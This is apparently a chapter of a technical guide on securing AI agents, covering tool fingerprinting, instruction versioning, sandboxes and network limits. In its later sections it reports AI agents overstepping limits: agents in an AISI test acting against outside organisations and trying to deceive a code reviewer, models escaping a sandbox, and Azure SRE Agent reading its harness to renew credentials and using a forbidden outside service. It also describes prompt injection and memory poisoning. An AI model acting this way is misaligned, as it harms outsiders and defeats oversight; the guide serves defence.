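A description can't show that a tool is genuine, because anyone can copy the description. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed up to eight impostors with the same description beside a genuine tool. Software that chose by description did little better than chance, which is one in nine when there are eight impostors.

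An allowlist with exact addresses blocks impostor servers and catches a published change of host, but it doesn't protect against an approved server that becomes malicious while keeping the same address.

### Fixed versions

If the shop runs the server's software on its own machines, it can keep running the exact version it reviewed and install updates only after another review. This blocks the simplest rug pull, in which a supplier publishes a malicious update and every customer installs it automatically. However, it also delays security fixes until they have been reviewed.

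A fixed version holds less still than it appears to. Chen and colleagues sent the same test requests to 59 tools from 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although the recorded version numbers had not moved:

- Three weather tools returned updated content, as they should.
- A tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation drifted until its answers no longer resembled the originals. On a scale where 0 is identical and 1 is entirely different, its score rose from 0.10 to 1.00 within 55 days.
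- Three tools changed their error messages after a reinstall, because their software accepted a range of versions of another package.

None of the changes appeared malicious. The last group's problem can be solved by also pinning the versions of all dependencies. Pinning doesn't work when the supplier runs the server, because the supplier decides which code runs there. The Grok Build uploads, for example, stopped when the company switched them off on its own servers, without users installing an update. A company with that control could also turn uploads on.

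### Fingerprinting `look_up_order`

The registry keeps no record of tool definitions, as Kraishan found, so the shop has to keep its own. A fingerprint does this cheaply. The invented shop's harness creates and checks one as follows:

1. It requests the tool list with the refund agent's credential.
2. It takes the full definition of `look_up_order`, including the descriptions of the arguments, and arranges the parts in a fixed order so that reshuffling them does not count as a change.
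3. It runs a hash function such as SHA-256 on the text. The result is a string of 64 characters, which is always the same for the same text and in practice different for any other.
4. The owner reads the definition and approves it. The harness stores the hash and a copy of the text.
5. Whenever the harness fetches the list again, it recalculates the hash. If the two differ, it suspends the tool by leaving it out of the model's input, and alerts the owner.

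Suppose the approved description reads: "Returns an order's items, price and delivery date. Use before issuing a refund." Then "before" changes to "after". An agent that followed the new text would issue the refund before checking the order. Because the hash no longer matches, the harness suspends `look_up_order`, and staff handle refunds until the owner has read the new wording.

| Change by the warehouse company | Does the hash change? | Result |
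|---|---|---|
| "Before" becomes "after" in the description | Yes | The harness suspends the tool |
| The company corrects a spelling mistake | Yes | The harness suspends the tool |
| The tool requires a new argument | Yes | The harness suspends the tool |
| The code starts to return other customers' orders | No | The agent keeps using the tool |
| The code starts to copy addresses to a stranger | No | The agent keeps using the tool |

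A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that a definition is safe. If the owner approves hostile text on the first day, it will keep passing the check as long as it stays the same. Many alerts will also be for harmless changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that suppliers had modified 32.5% of their servers' original tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%. An owner who gets an alert for every spelling correction may start approving changes without reading them, so the harness should show the old and new text side by side with the changed words marked.

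If the harness checks the hash at every fetch, the model never sees text that has not passed the check. A server's reply includes a time limit for reusing the list, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The official software for building servers sets this limit to zero by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. The check should cover every approved tool, including those that have never changed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed registry descriptions for 89 days and found that rechecking servers based on their past changes leaves too much uncovered. It recommends tying approval to the exact content and regularly checking the whole list.

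#### Testing what the code does

Some changes to a tool's code show up in its responses. Chen and colleagues' method records the tool's responses to test requests at approval, later repeats a secret selection of those requests, and refuses the tool if the responses differ too much. They tested it on an agent doing 16 tasks with tools that had begun to return altered results. Without the check, 15 tasks received at least one wrong value, although the benchmark scored every task as successful. The check reduced the number of affected tasks to 9.

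The wrong values that remained came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the altered behaviour. The method also requires the tool to be trustworthy at the start, and a single check in this trial could take up to 512 requests. Each request actually runs the tool, so the shop could not test `issue_refund` this way on live accounts.

A few requests would be enough to test `look_up_order`. The shop could set up a fictitious customer with three known orders and, every morning, request those orders and one belonging to a second fictitious customer. A correct server returns the first three and refuses the fourth. This test would catch a fault that exposed every customer's orders, but not code that answered correctly while copying the addresses elsewhere.

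### A gateway for every call

A gateway is a program that sits between agents and MCP servers and handles every call. IMDA suggests using gateways to admit only trusted servers, filter sensitive data and log traffic. Under the July specification, each request over the web now carries the tool's name in its header, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call without reading the rest of the message, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026).

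The invented shop's gateway would hold the allowlist and the fingerprints in one place. If the shop later built a second agent for delivery questions, both agents would use the same approved definition of `look_up_order`, and the owner could suspend the tool for both at once. The gateway could also remove phone numbers from the warehouse company's replies, since refunds don't require them.

A gateway works only if agents cannot bypass it. Some MCP servers run on the same machine as the agent and communicate with it directly, so their calls never cross the network. An agent with open internet access could also contact a server by another route. The shop therefore has to block both routes in the runtime environment. Even then, the gateway records only what is sent to the warehouse company and what comes back. If the company's code copies an address to a stranger after receiving a legitimate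 request, the log shows an ordinary lookup. The best protection is to limit the data sent to the company and hold the company to a contract.

### GovTech's rollout of coding assistants

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds the government's digital services. Its experience, which IMDA recounts, shows how these controls burden the people who work with them. In October 2025, after tests that included compromised MCP servers, GovTech gave its staff the coding assistants Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in agent mode. It added Claude Code in April 2026.

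The first phase had three restrictions. Only GovTech's own employees could use the assistants, because the agency could train a small group more easily than the whole government. Employees could use them only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and held less sensitive data. The assistants could not connect to any MCP server, but they could still plan and carry out tasks with their built-in tools in the developer's own environment.

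An organization that bans all outside tools doesn't have to approve any, but it loses whatever those tools would have contributed. GovTech used the time to build central logging and monitoring and to try out what it calls its MCP Governance Framework. In the first version, developers connected to approved servers from inside a container, a form of sandbox that packages a program with its own files and settings. A red team, which attacks a system to test it, checked whether the safeguards held against outside threats.

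The design required developers to set up complicated containers on their own machines and GovTech to host the supporting infrastructure. The agency also had problems with network trust settings, and constant approval requests tired the people who had to answer them. To reduce these requests, GovTech let users choose sandboxes built into the operating system, where an agent could run some commands without asking each time.

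For outside tools, GovTech dropped the requirement for local containers and its own hosting. Where available, the revised design uses the coding assistants' built-in sandboxes and an MCP gateway managed by the internet company Cloudflare. GovTech's developers get access first and the rest of the government later. The first approved connection is to the design program Figma, and others, such as GitLab, will follow according to demand and risk. When IMDA published its account in May 2026, the second phase was just beginning, which extends the coding assistants to developers in other agencies and then to outside vendors and contractors.

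IMDA does not report how many developers took part, how many calls the controls blocked or whether any incident occurred, so we cannot tell whether the simpler design is as safe as the first. One plausible advantage is that developers are less likely to look for a way round a control that takes little effort to follow. However, the simpler design relies more on suppliers. Some built-in sandboxes, like Codex's, do not cover MCP tools. Cloudflare's gateway now handles the traffic between government developers and their tools, so Cloudflare is another outside supplier that needs a named owner and a review.

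## Versioning the instructions

The fingerprint on `look_up_order` protects a single tool definition. Before the model handles a ticket, it also receives instructions from the vendor that built the harness, from the shop, and from any documents the harness fetches. Different people can change these instructions without telling one another. The table lists the possible sources, with most examples taken from the invented refund agent.

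| Source | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's harness | General rules on style and tool use | The vendor, with any new release |
| Tool definitions | The description of `look_up_order` | Whoever supplies the tool |
| The operator's system prompt | "Ask for a photo of any damaged item" | The shop's developers |
| Project files, such as AGENTS.md | "Run the tests after every change" | Anyone who can edit the project's code |
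| Skills | Steps for handling a lost parcel | The skill's author |
| Memory | Notes saved during earlier tickets | The agent, and anyone who can influence what it saves |
| Retrieved documents | The shop's returns policy | Whoever edits the document store |

The operator is the organisation that runs the agent, in this case the shop. Project files are plain-text guides for coding agents. The refund agent does not read one, but a coding agent that maintained the refund agent's software would. A skill is a package of instructions for one kind of task. The harness usually gives the model a list of skills with short descriptions and loads a skill's full text only when a task needs it.

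Memory differs from the other sources because the model writes it. A dishonest customer's ticket could lead the refund agent to save a note that this customer always qualifies for a refund, and the note would then enter later inputs without anyone at the shop approving it. The agent can handle each refund ticket without remembering earlier ones, so the shop's safest choice is to give it no memory.

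The sources can also contradict one another. Suppose the system prompt allows returns within 30 days and the returns policy allows 14. The harness passes both to the model without reporting an error, and the model follows one of them. Labelling messages by role only partly solves this problem. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examined the system prompts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI from February 2026 and found that none fully specified which source takes precedence when system instructions, configuration files, user messages and text from tools disagree.

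A message's role does not reliably show who wrote it, either. Paixão and colleagues found that Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code put some of their own background information in messages with the user's role. Both sometimes also insert a reply the model never wrote, "Got it. Thanks for the context!", under the assistant's role. Someone using such a record to investigate a bad refund could easily blame the customer for text that came from the harness.

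### What 1,886 releases sent to their models

Coding agents generally do not show users the full instruction stack, so Paixão and colleagues intercepted it. They tried to run all 1,911 stable releases of five coding agents published before 25 August 2026. Each release ran once in a new container with an empty working folder and the same test message, "I AM THE USER PROMPT". They redirected each release's requests from its model provider to a local server, which saved the first request meant for the main model. Twenty-five releases failed before sending that request, leaving 1,886.

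| Agent | Tool definitions as a share of the latest request | Size of the latest request compared with the first release's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 77.4% | 2.3 times as large |
| Qwen Code | 72.3% | 4.5 times as large |
| OpenCode | 63.2% | Almost a quarter smaller |
| Codex | 40.5% | 7.8 times as large |
| Gemini CLI | 18.9% | 1.4 times as large |

A company that versions only the system prompt would miss most of what some agents send to the model. In the latest Claude Code release captured, the system prompt took up 9,517 of 74,078 characters, or 13%. The 20 tool definitions took up 57,346 and included rules of conduct as well as argument formats. The description of one tool, Workflow, was longer than all the instruction text outside the tool definitions. It allowed the model to use the tool only when the user explicitly asked for several agents to work together.

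Permissions and hard-to-reverse operations typically took up only 2% to 6% of the instruction text. This is not necessarily a weakness, since one short rule may be enough and a vendor can enforce limits in software instead.

The researchers then compared each release with the one before it, ignoring dates, version numbers and other values that change by themselves. In 29% of these comparisons, an instruction or a tool definition had changed. Most changes were small, with a median for each agent of between 0.6% and 2.0% of the request, but five to ten large releases accounted for half of each agent's edits. Total length is a poor guide to how much has changed. Across the five agents, new releases added 306,176 characters of instruction text and removed 263,685, so the text grew by only 42,491.

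In one of the largest changes, Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding others when needed, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. Version 2.1.70 restored the definitions the next day. Paixão and colleagues do not report why, or whether any user's work suffered. Smaller revisions can also confuse a team that doesn't know about them. Claude Code's rule on code comments changed five times, from a ban on all comments "unless asked" in some releases to an instruction to match the surrounding code in later ones. Developers who noticed a change in their agent's behavior might have blamed the model or their own project file.

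Claude Code had 494 releases in about 18 months, nearly one a day. A company that installs updates automatically could therefore get new instructions several times a month. It can avoid this by pinning the harness version, as it would for a third-party tool, and reviewing the instruction stack before each update.

#### Why developers changed the text

The researchers looked for the reason behind each change in the four agents with public source code, leaving out Claude Code because its source is closed. They traced the changes to a total of 496 pull requests (proposed code changes that others can review) and commits made without a pull request. A model then classified the reasons developers gave in their messages and discussions. On a sample checked beforehand, its classifications had closely matched those of human reviewers.

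Only 236 units (48%) included a direct explanation of why the instructions had changed. Another 208 (42%) included an explanation of only the accompanying code change, such as a new feature. The remaining 52 included no reason at all. Developers gave no reason in 7% of pull requests, compared with 38% of commits made without a pull request. A review process may prompt developers to explain themselves, although they may also skip review mainly for changes that seem too minor to explain.

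Developers rarely gave safety as a reason. Of the 24 units that changed the rules on permissions or risky operations and included a reason, safety was a stated reason in two and the model's behaviour in 13. Some developers may have had safety in mind without writing it down, but a later maintainer can't know that and has to guess whether an odd, unexplained rule still prevents a real problem or only works around a fault in an old model. Deleting the rule could bring back the problem, but keeping every such rule lets outdated ones build up in the stack.

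The study recorded only each agent's first request, in an empty folder, so it missed project files, the full text of skills and anything the harness fetched later. It also did not test how the changes affected the agents' work.

### Contradictory and outdated rules

Mason looked more closely at one Claude Code release from February 2026, which had a 1,490-line prompt. After dividing the prompt into 56 blocks and comparing related ones, Mason found 21 conflicts and other flaws. Four were direct contradictions. One part of the prompt required the model always to use a to-do list tool, while the procedures for committing code and opening pull requests prohibited it. Another 13 were rules repeated in two or three places with slightly different wording. These copies may agree now, but an editor who changes one can easily overlook the others.

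Gemini CLI's prompt had a similar problem. It required a sentence of explanation before every tool call, but also limited replies to fewer than three lines and prohibited routine narration of tool use. No model could follow all three rules on a task with many steps.

Mason read the prompts without running the agents, so there is no evidence of how often these contradictions caused mistakes. Only one person labelled the 21 flaws. The larger total of 152 findings from all three prompts is even less reliable because language models generated them. In October 2026 Mason withdrew a claim that human review had guarded against invented findings, since nobody had recorded a verdict on each one. The low cost is still a good argument for running such checks. Having models read all three prompts cost $0.27, and Mason estimates that fairly simple software could have caught 20 of the 21 flaws in Claude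 Code's prompt.

Project files add another layer of instructions, which the vendor does not control. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports that more than 40,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md. It is less clear whether the files help. McMillan cites a test by researchers at ETH Zurich in which such files tended to reduce the agents' success and raised the cost of running the model by more than 20%. Mason, citing the same work, attributes the drop to files written by language models. An outdated file can do more direct damage, as when Codex CLI rewrote working code to match one.

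### How closely agents follow a project file

McMillan tested the common beliefs that an agent follows an instruction in a project file less often if the file is long, if the instruction is in the wrong place, if there are several files, or if another file contradicts it. The instruction was to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. Claude Code repeated five programming tasks across 1,650 sessions, and software checked 16,050 functions for the comment. Without the instruction, the comment never appeared.

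| What McMillan varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| File length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position: five places from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files: one, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four factors made a detectable difference. Within the range tested, there is fairly strong evidence that length and contradiction had little effect. For position and the number of files, the experiment can only rule out differences larger than about six percentage points.

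The type of task mattered far more. The agent added the comment to 84.4% of functions when it built a button and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell as a session went on, by an average of 5.6% with each further function, although the pattern varied between tasks and McMillan noticed it only after seeing the data. The steepest drop was in one type of file for an analytics page, where compliance fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards.

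These percentages do not transfer to other rules. The comment had no purpose in the task, and an agent might take "never refund an order twice" more seriously. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6, now an older model, in a single TypeScript program. The contradicting instruction prohibited comments inside functions in general and did not mention `@tracked`, so a more explicit one might have had more effect.

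Even so, the agent followed a simple, harmless instruction only about two-thirds of the time, and cutting the project file from 500 lines to 100 would probably not have helped. Important rules therefore need to be backed by enforced limits.

### Defining when a task is done

Instructions can also improve results, particularly when they describe what finished work looks like. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested this on 25 simulated prior-authorisation cases, in which a doctor's office asks a health insurer to approve treatment in advance. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to bring each case to the right outcome using simulated healthcare software. It got one attempt per case with each set of instructions.

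| Instructions | Cases completed correctly |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| A general procedure of about 5,200 characters | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| The procedure and general advice on making decisions | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| All of the above and a definition of "done" for each case | 17 of 25 (68%) |

The definition of "done" listed what a complete submission had to contain, based on the case's own policy and published standards. Its most useful correction concerned medical codes. The agent had been choosing codes a textbook might prefer, but the benchmark rewarded the codes the doctor had recorded in the patient's chart.

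The rise from 40% to 68% overstates the definition's own effect, because the final version also added general advice. Removing the case-specific facts lowered the score to 48%. With the facts, the agent passed seven cases it had failed without them and failed two it had passed. With only 25 cases, that net gain of five could be due to chance. Johnson and Naimi had also refined the facts after seeing which checks the agent failed on the same cases. They never used the hidden answers, and they froze the text before the final run, but only new cases could show how well the method generalises.

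The method did not work everywhere. On care-management cases, the general procedure scored 56% and the case-specific version 40%, although the two runs used different simulated patients. Long instructions can also hinder a weaker model. The smaller model Qwen3.6, tested on 20 cases, succeeded twice with no extra instructions, once with the full procedure and four times with a single sentence telling it to check that its changes had been saved.

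The general procedure told the model to bring each case to its correct final status and never leave a decision blank. On some cases, the model then submitted requests it should have withheld. Telling it that it could disagree with the software's recommendation changed nothing. Rewriting the paragraph so that refusing, gathering more information and escalating also counted as complete outcomes fixed the case that had been hardest to fix. An instruction to "resolve every ticket" could similarly push the refund agent towards paying. A better version would count a ticket as done once the agent has paid a valid claim, refused an invalid one, asked for missing evidence or passed the case to staff.

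### Requiring a reviewer and a reason

The shop should keep its system prompt, skills and standard documents under version control, using software that stores every version with its author and date. Git is enough for this. Text from outside suppliers belongs there too, as a copy of each version the shop has approved. When someone proposes a change to a file, a second person has to approve it before it takes effect.

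The proposal should give a reason for the instruction itself, since more than half of the units in Paixão and colleagues' study did not. For the change to "resolve every ticket", the invented shop's record might read:

- **Problem:** Last week the agent paid 14 damage claims that had no photo.
- **Change:** Asking for evidence now counts as completing a ticket.
- **Expected effect:** Fewer unsupported refunds, and more customers waiting for a second reply.
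- **Written for:** The model and harness version now in use.
- **Review:** When either of those changes, or after six months.

A later maintainer can use the last two entries to justify deleting the rule. The reviewer should read the new wording alongside the rest of the stack, because a sentence that is sensible by itself may contradict one elsewhere. If two sources contain the same fact, such as the number of days allowed for returns, the reviewer should ask for one copy to be removed.

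Software has to enforce the review, as an incident at the AI company xAI showed. In May 2025, its chatbot Grok began replying to unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change that directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

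Requiring approval in the version-control software would have helped only if the live chatbot could not load its prompt from anywhere else. The invented shop should therefore let the harness read instructions only from the approved store, and should not give developers the password to edit the live copy by hand.

Reviewers can also approve a bad instruction. Anthropic's instruction limiting the length of Claude Code's replies looked harmless, and its drawbacks showed up only in wider testing. Approved instructions should therefore go through a trial before full release.

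### Saving the assembled input

The files in version control are often templates, with gaps that the harness fills when it runs. The refund agent's system prompt might contain the placeholder `{returns_policy}`. If staff edit the policy, the template stays the same but the model receives different instructions. A harness update can also change the model's input without changing any of the shop's files. Paixão and colleagues traced changes in the open-source agents and found that a single line of code could switch the model to a different prompt file, with no edit to either file.

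The shop therefore has to save the complete input that the model receives as well as the template. It can copy the researchers' method:

1. It starts the exact release of the agent in a sandbox, with an invented test ticket that contains no customer's data.
2. It redirects the harness from the model provider to a small recording program, which saves the whole request.
3. It replaces values that change by themselves, such as the date, with placeholders. Otherwise the fingerprint would change every day.
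4. It calculates one fingerprint for the full text and one for each source.
5. It compares these with the fingerprints of the last approved version and blocks the release if any unapproved part has changed.

Separate fingerprints show where a change came from. If only the part from the vendor's harness differs, the reviewer can read just that part instead of rereading tens of thousands of characters. The shop should also keep the text, because the old wording can't be recovered from a fingerprint.

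The first request does not contain everything, because the agent may load a skill after reading the ticket or retrieve a document after finding the order. The shop should therefore run test tickets that trigger each skill and retrieval, and save those inputs too. It still cannot save the definitions of some built-in tools, such as web search, that certain providers let a harness request by type alone. These definitions reach the model without passing through the harness, so the provider could change them without affecting the fingerprint.

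For real tickets, the agent's log can store the fingerprint instead of another copy of the same instructions. If a customer complains in March about a refused refund, staff can use the fingerprint to look up the exact wording in force when the agent refused it.

### Retiring expired documents

Version control preserves old documents, which helps investigations but is dangerous if the agent can still retrieve them. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, had this problem with TracyAI, an agent system that answers questionnaires about a business's security. IMDA reports that a large financial institution in Hong Kong used TracyAI to cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes.

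During early development, TracyAI gave inaccurate answers for two related reasons. Its document store held several versions of the same document, some of them expired, and old questionnaires with answers based on documents that had since expired. Deleting the expired documents would have fixed only the first problem, because the old answers would still have contained outdated facts.

Cyber Sierra built a map of how its documents, policies and certificates relate to one another, and labelled them with details such as version, expiry date, location and topic. Ordinary software now uses the labels to select current, relevant documents before the agent sees them. The software enforces this limit, whereas an instruction to prefer recent documents would have relied on the agent to follow it. The selection still depends on somebody entering the right dates. IMDA does not report how many errors the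 change prevented.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general system for controlling the documents that agents read. Every document is either a draft or published, and agents normally receive only published ones. An organisation can turn on a rule that prevents authors from publishing their own work, even if they have the power to approve documents. The rule is off by default, and while it is off, new documents become available to agents without review.

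ContextNest also links the versions of a document so that nobody can quietly rewrite its history. Each version's hash depends on the previous one:

`hash(n) = SHA-256(hash(n−1) : content hash(n) : version(n) : editor(n) : time(n))`

If someone changes the text of version 3 of the returns policy, or the recorded name of its editor, the stored hash for version 3 no longer matches, and neither does any later one. This exposes tampering but does not prevent it. A person with full access to the store could hide the change by recalculating every hash, so the shop should keep a copy of the latest hash where the policy's editors can't reach it.

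The evidence that ContextNest improves answers is weak. Sulpovar and colleagues wrote outdated versions of six documents and asked a model 30 questions on which the old and current versions disagreed. When ContextNest chose the documents by their labels, the model answered 97% correctly. With an ordinary keyword search, it answered 93% correctly when old versions were included and 90% when they were excluded. ContextNest's lead amounts to one or two questions, and excluding the old versions did not improve the keyword search. Sulpovar's company also maintains the software. In one clear example of the danger, the search returned a retired technical standard and the model confidently presented it as current.

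The invented shop needs only a simple form of these controls. Suppose it shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 on 1 September. Each version of the policy gets a start date, an end date and a list of the texts that depend on it, including the reply template that states the returns period. When the old version expires, the software flags the template for review.

However, the shop can't always give the agent the newest policy. A customer who bought a kettle on 28 August may still be entitled to 30 days, even if they complain in September. The software should choose the policy version by the order date, which `look_up_order` supplies, and give the model only that version.

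## Building the place where the agent runs

An agent with approved tools and reviewed instructions can still do damage if its machine has files, credentials and network connections that the job does not need. To build a safer place for it, a team first chooses the kind of isolation, then decides which files the agent can read and change, where it can send data, where its credentials are kept, how to separate test systems from live ones, how much time and money it may use, and what to delete afterwards.

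### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and small virtual machines

The common kinds of isolation differ mainly in whether the agent shares the host machine's kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every program's access to files, memory and the network. An operating-system sandbox runs a program directly on the host, but the system refuses any request that breaks that program's rules. A container gives a program its own files and settings but still uses the host's kernel. A small virtual machine, or microVM, behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel.

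| | Operating-system sandbox | Container | Small virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it isolates | Chosen programs and anything they start | A program with its own files, settings and network rules | A whole simulated computer |
| What it shares with the host | The kernel, installed software and any permitted files | The kernel and any connected folders | The hardware, the software that divides it up and any connected folders |
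| Speed | Starts almost at once | Usually starts within seconds | Uses more memory and often starts more slowly, though some start fast enough for interactive work |
| Convenience | The agent uses the developer's own tools and files | Somebody has to build and update the package | As for a container, and files are harder to pass in and out |

Convenience can decide the matter in practice, as it seems to have done when GovTech dropped its requirement for local containers.

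Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let code inside a container take over the host. Code in a microVM would also have to break through the layer that separates virtual machines. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers for Azure SRE Agent to give each agent its own kernel. A container is a reasonable choice for an agent that can only call a few fixed functions. If the agent writes and runs its own code, and strangers can influence what it writes, a microVM is worth the extra effort. Strong isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites an OpenAI disclosure that models escaped a sealed sandbox during an evaluation through a previously unknown flaw.

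Protection also depends on which parts of the agent are inside the boundary. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only the commands the agent runs. The agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that the harness runs at set points) still run directly on the host. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine restricts those as well. Two companies that both "sandbox Claude Code" may therefore have different protection. However, when everything is enclosed together, model-written code may be able to read or alter the harness that limits it.

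### Files and network destinations

A coding agent usually needs to read the project folder and the programming tools. It rarely needs the rest of the developer's home folder, where passwords and login keys are often stored. It also has to write to the project, and Anthropic warns that a sandbox does not protect code in a folder the agent can change. If the agent alters a test script and the developer later runs it on their laptop outside the sandbox, the script has all the developer's access.

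Agents can also learn more from their surroundings than the owner expects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified the institute by name despite some initial countermeasures, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. User names, internal addresses and old logs are therefore worth removing from an agent's environment, since an attacker could use prompt injection to ask the agent for them.

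For network access, the safest start is to block all outgoing traffic, then allow destinations as the task requires them. Roy and Narang describe a trial of this approach with Claude Code and an MCP server. Inspecting the requests the task didn't need revealed that some carried telemetry, or usage data.

A list of permitted destinations limits where an agent can send data, but not what data it sends. If a coding agent can reach GitHub to save its work, a planted instruction might get it to publish private code in an attacker's GitHub repository. The model provider also receives everything in the model's input, however well the sandbox isolates the agent.

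File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out the keys a developer uses to log in to other computers. Without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

#### Fewer permission requests

Once both limits are in place, the harness can let the agent work within them and ask for permission only when the agent tries to go beyond them. This arrangement is now common. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found sandboxing and approval among the recurring features of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

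Anthropic found that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, which should make it easier for developers to read each remaining request properly. But the figure dates from 2025, comes from the company's internal testing, and counts interruptions rather than harmful actions. A sandbox with overly permissive rules would reduce requests just as much.

Microsoft gives no such figure for Azure SRE Agent, and the saving there is probably smaller. A coding agent makes most of its changes to files inside the sandbox, where mistakes are easy to undo. Azure SRE Agent repairs live cloud systems, so its important changes take effect outside the sandbox. It can read data without approval, but a person has to approve every change, and the system blocks deletions.

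### AISI's test with internet access on

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing the code. The reviewer rejected it, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

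None of the agents broke out of its sandbox. The virtual machines kept them away from AISI's other systems, as intended, but the internet connection let them reach systems outside AISI.

AISI did not repeat the runs with the connection off, so this was not a controlled comparison. It also says the agents acted this way partly because faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible to solve as intended, and partly because nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But an agent with no route to the internet could not have contacted the reviewer. AISI now requires a positive reason for internet access in these tests and is adding the finer network controls it already used in its other evaluations.

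Someone also has to check that a network meant to be closed actually is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One case occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

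Anthropic now asks outside organisations to verify the network settings before every cybersecurity evaluation when they test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. It also asks them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas a false description may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

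### Why Microsoft rebuilt Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft published its account of Azure SRE Agent in August 2026, after a year of running it in production. Four incidents led to the redesign, and none involved an attacker:

- In an early test, the agent's temporary GitHub credential expired. The agent read the harness's source code, worked out the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new credentials to disk for later use.
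- The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the internet and sent the image there, although the prompt forbade this. The picture was only a test image, but a customer's data could have left the same way.
- The agent came across a password or similar secret in a customer's code. It repeated the secret in its report and also stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
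- The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in which a shutdown had been safe.

In the original design, the harness, the tools, the credentials and the model's own code were all on one machine. That made the GitHub incident possible, because the agent could read the code that controlled its access. More checks inside the harness would not have solved the problem, since code on the same machine can alter, stop or bypass them.

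Microsoft therefore split the system in two. A trusted runtime now handles the agent's main loop, applies policy and manages credentials. The model's code and tools run in a separate microVM for each agent, and the microVM communicates with the runtime through a narrow set of permitted requests. Inside the microVM, the agent can inspect files and start programs freely, but it cannot reach the files of the software that governs it. The default block on outgoing traffic also sits outside the microVM, where the model's code cannot change it.

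#### How a proxy uses a credential the agent never sees

The split left one difficulty. Programs in the microVM still have to log in to services such as GitHub, and any credential stored there would be available to everything else running beside them. Restricting the network would not be enough, because a thief could often send the credential through a service the agent is allowed to use. Microsoft's answer is a proxy, a program that all outgoing requests pass through. When the agent saves code to GitHub, it works as follows:

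1. The program git asks for a credential in its usual way. It receives a handle, a string of characters that is worthless anywhere except at the proxy.
2. Git sends its request with the handle attached.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the tool call now in progress, that the request is going to the authorised repository, that the operation is the approved one, and that the handle is unused.
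4. If every check passes, the proxy adds a short-lived credential and forwards the request to GitHub.
5. The handle stops working once the request is complete.

The credential never enters the microVM's files or memory, the model's input or the logs. The web version of Claude Code uses a similar proxy for git. Anthropic says the proxy checks which branch the agent is writing to before it attaches the real credential.

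A proxy does not hide secrets contained in the data an agent reads. The customer's secret in the third bullet above was ordinary text in a file the agent had good reason to read. The token that PocketOS's agent found was also in a file, so a proxy alone would not have hidden it. Microsoft is testing software that removes secrets from tool results before the model receives them, but it can remove only the secrets it recognises. Isolation also does not prevent an agent from acting on a wrong decision through a permitted route, as happened when the agent shut down the virtual machine. Preventing that requires checking the specific action at the time of the call.

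#### What the account leaves open

The incidents are good evidence against the old layout, and the reasons for the new one are convincing, but Microsoft gives no measured results, such as how many attempts the new boundaries have blocked, how often the agent still fails or how much work the redesign has saved. After the redesign, Microsoft also found that an action it had blocked through one tool was still possible through another route. A company that copies the design should therefore list every route to a dangerous effect.

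Customers also need to check their own settings. Microsoft's documentation describes three network modes. One routes traffic through the customer's own virtual network, "Limited" restricts particular destinations, and "Unrestricted" is meant for short-term development and testing without sensitive data. Unrestricted is the default, so a customer who doesn't change it may not get the blocked network that the August account describes.

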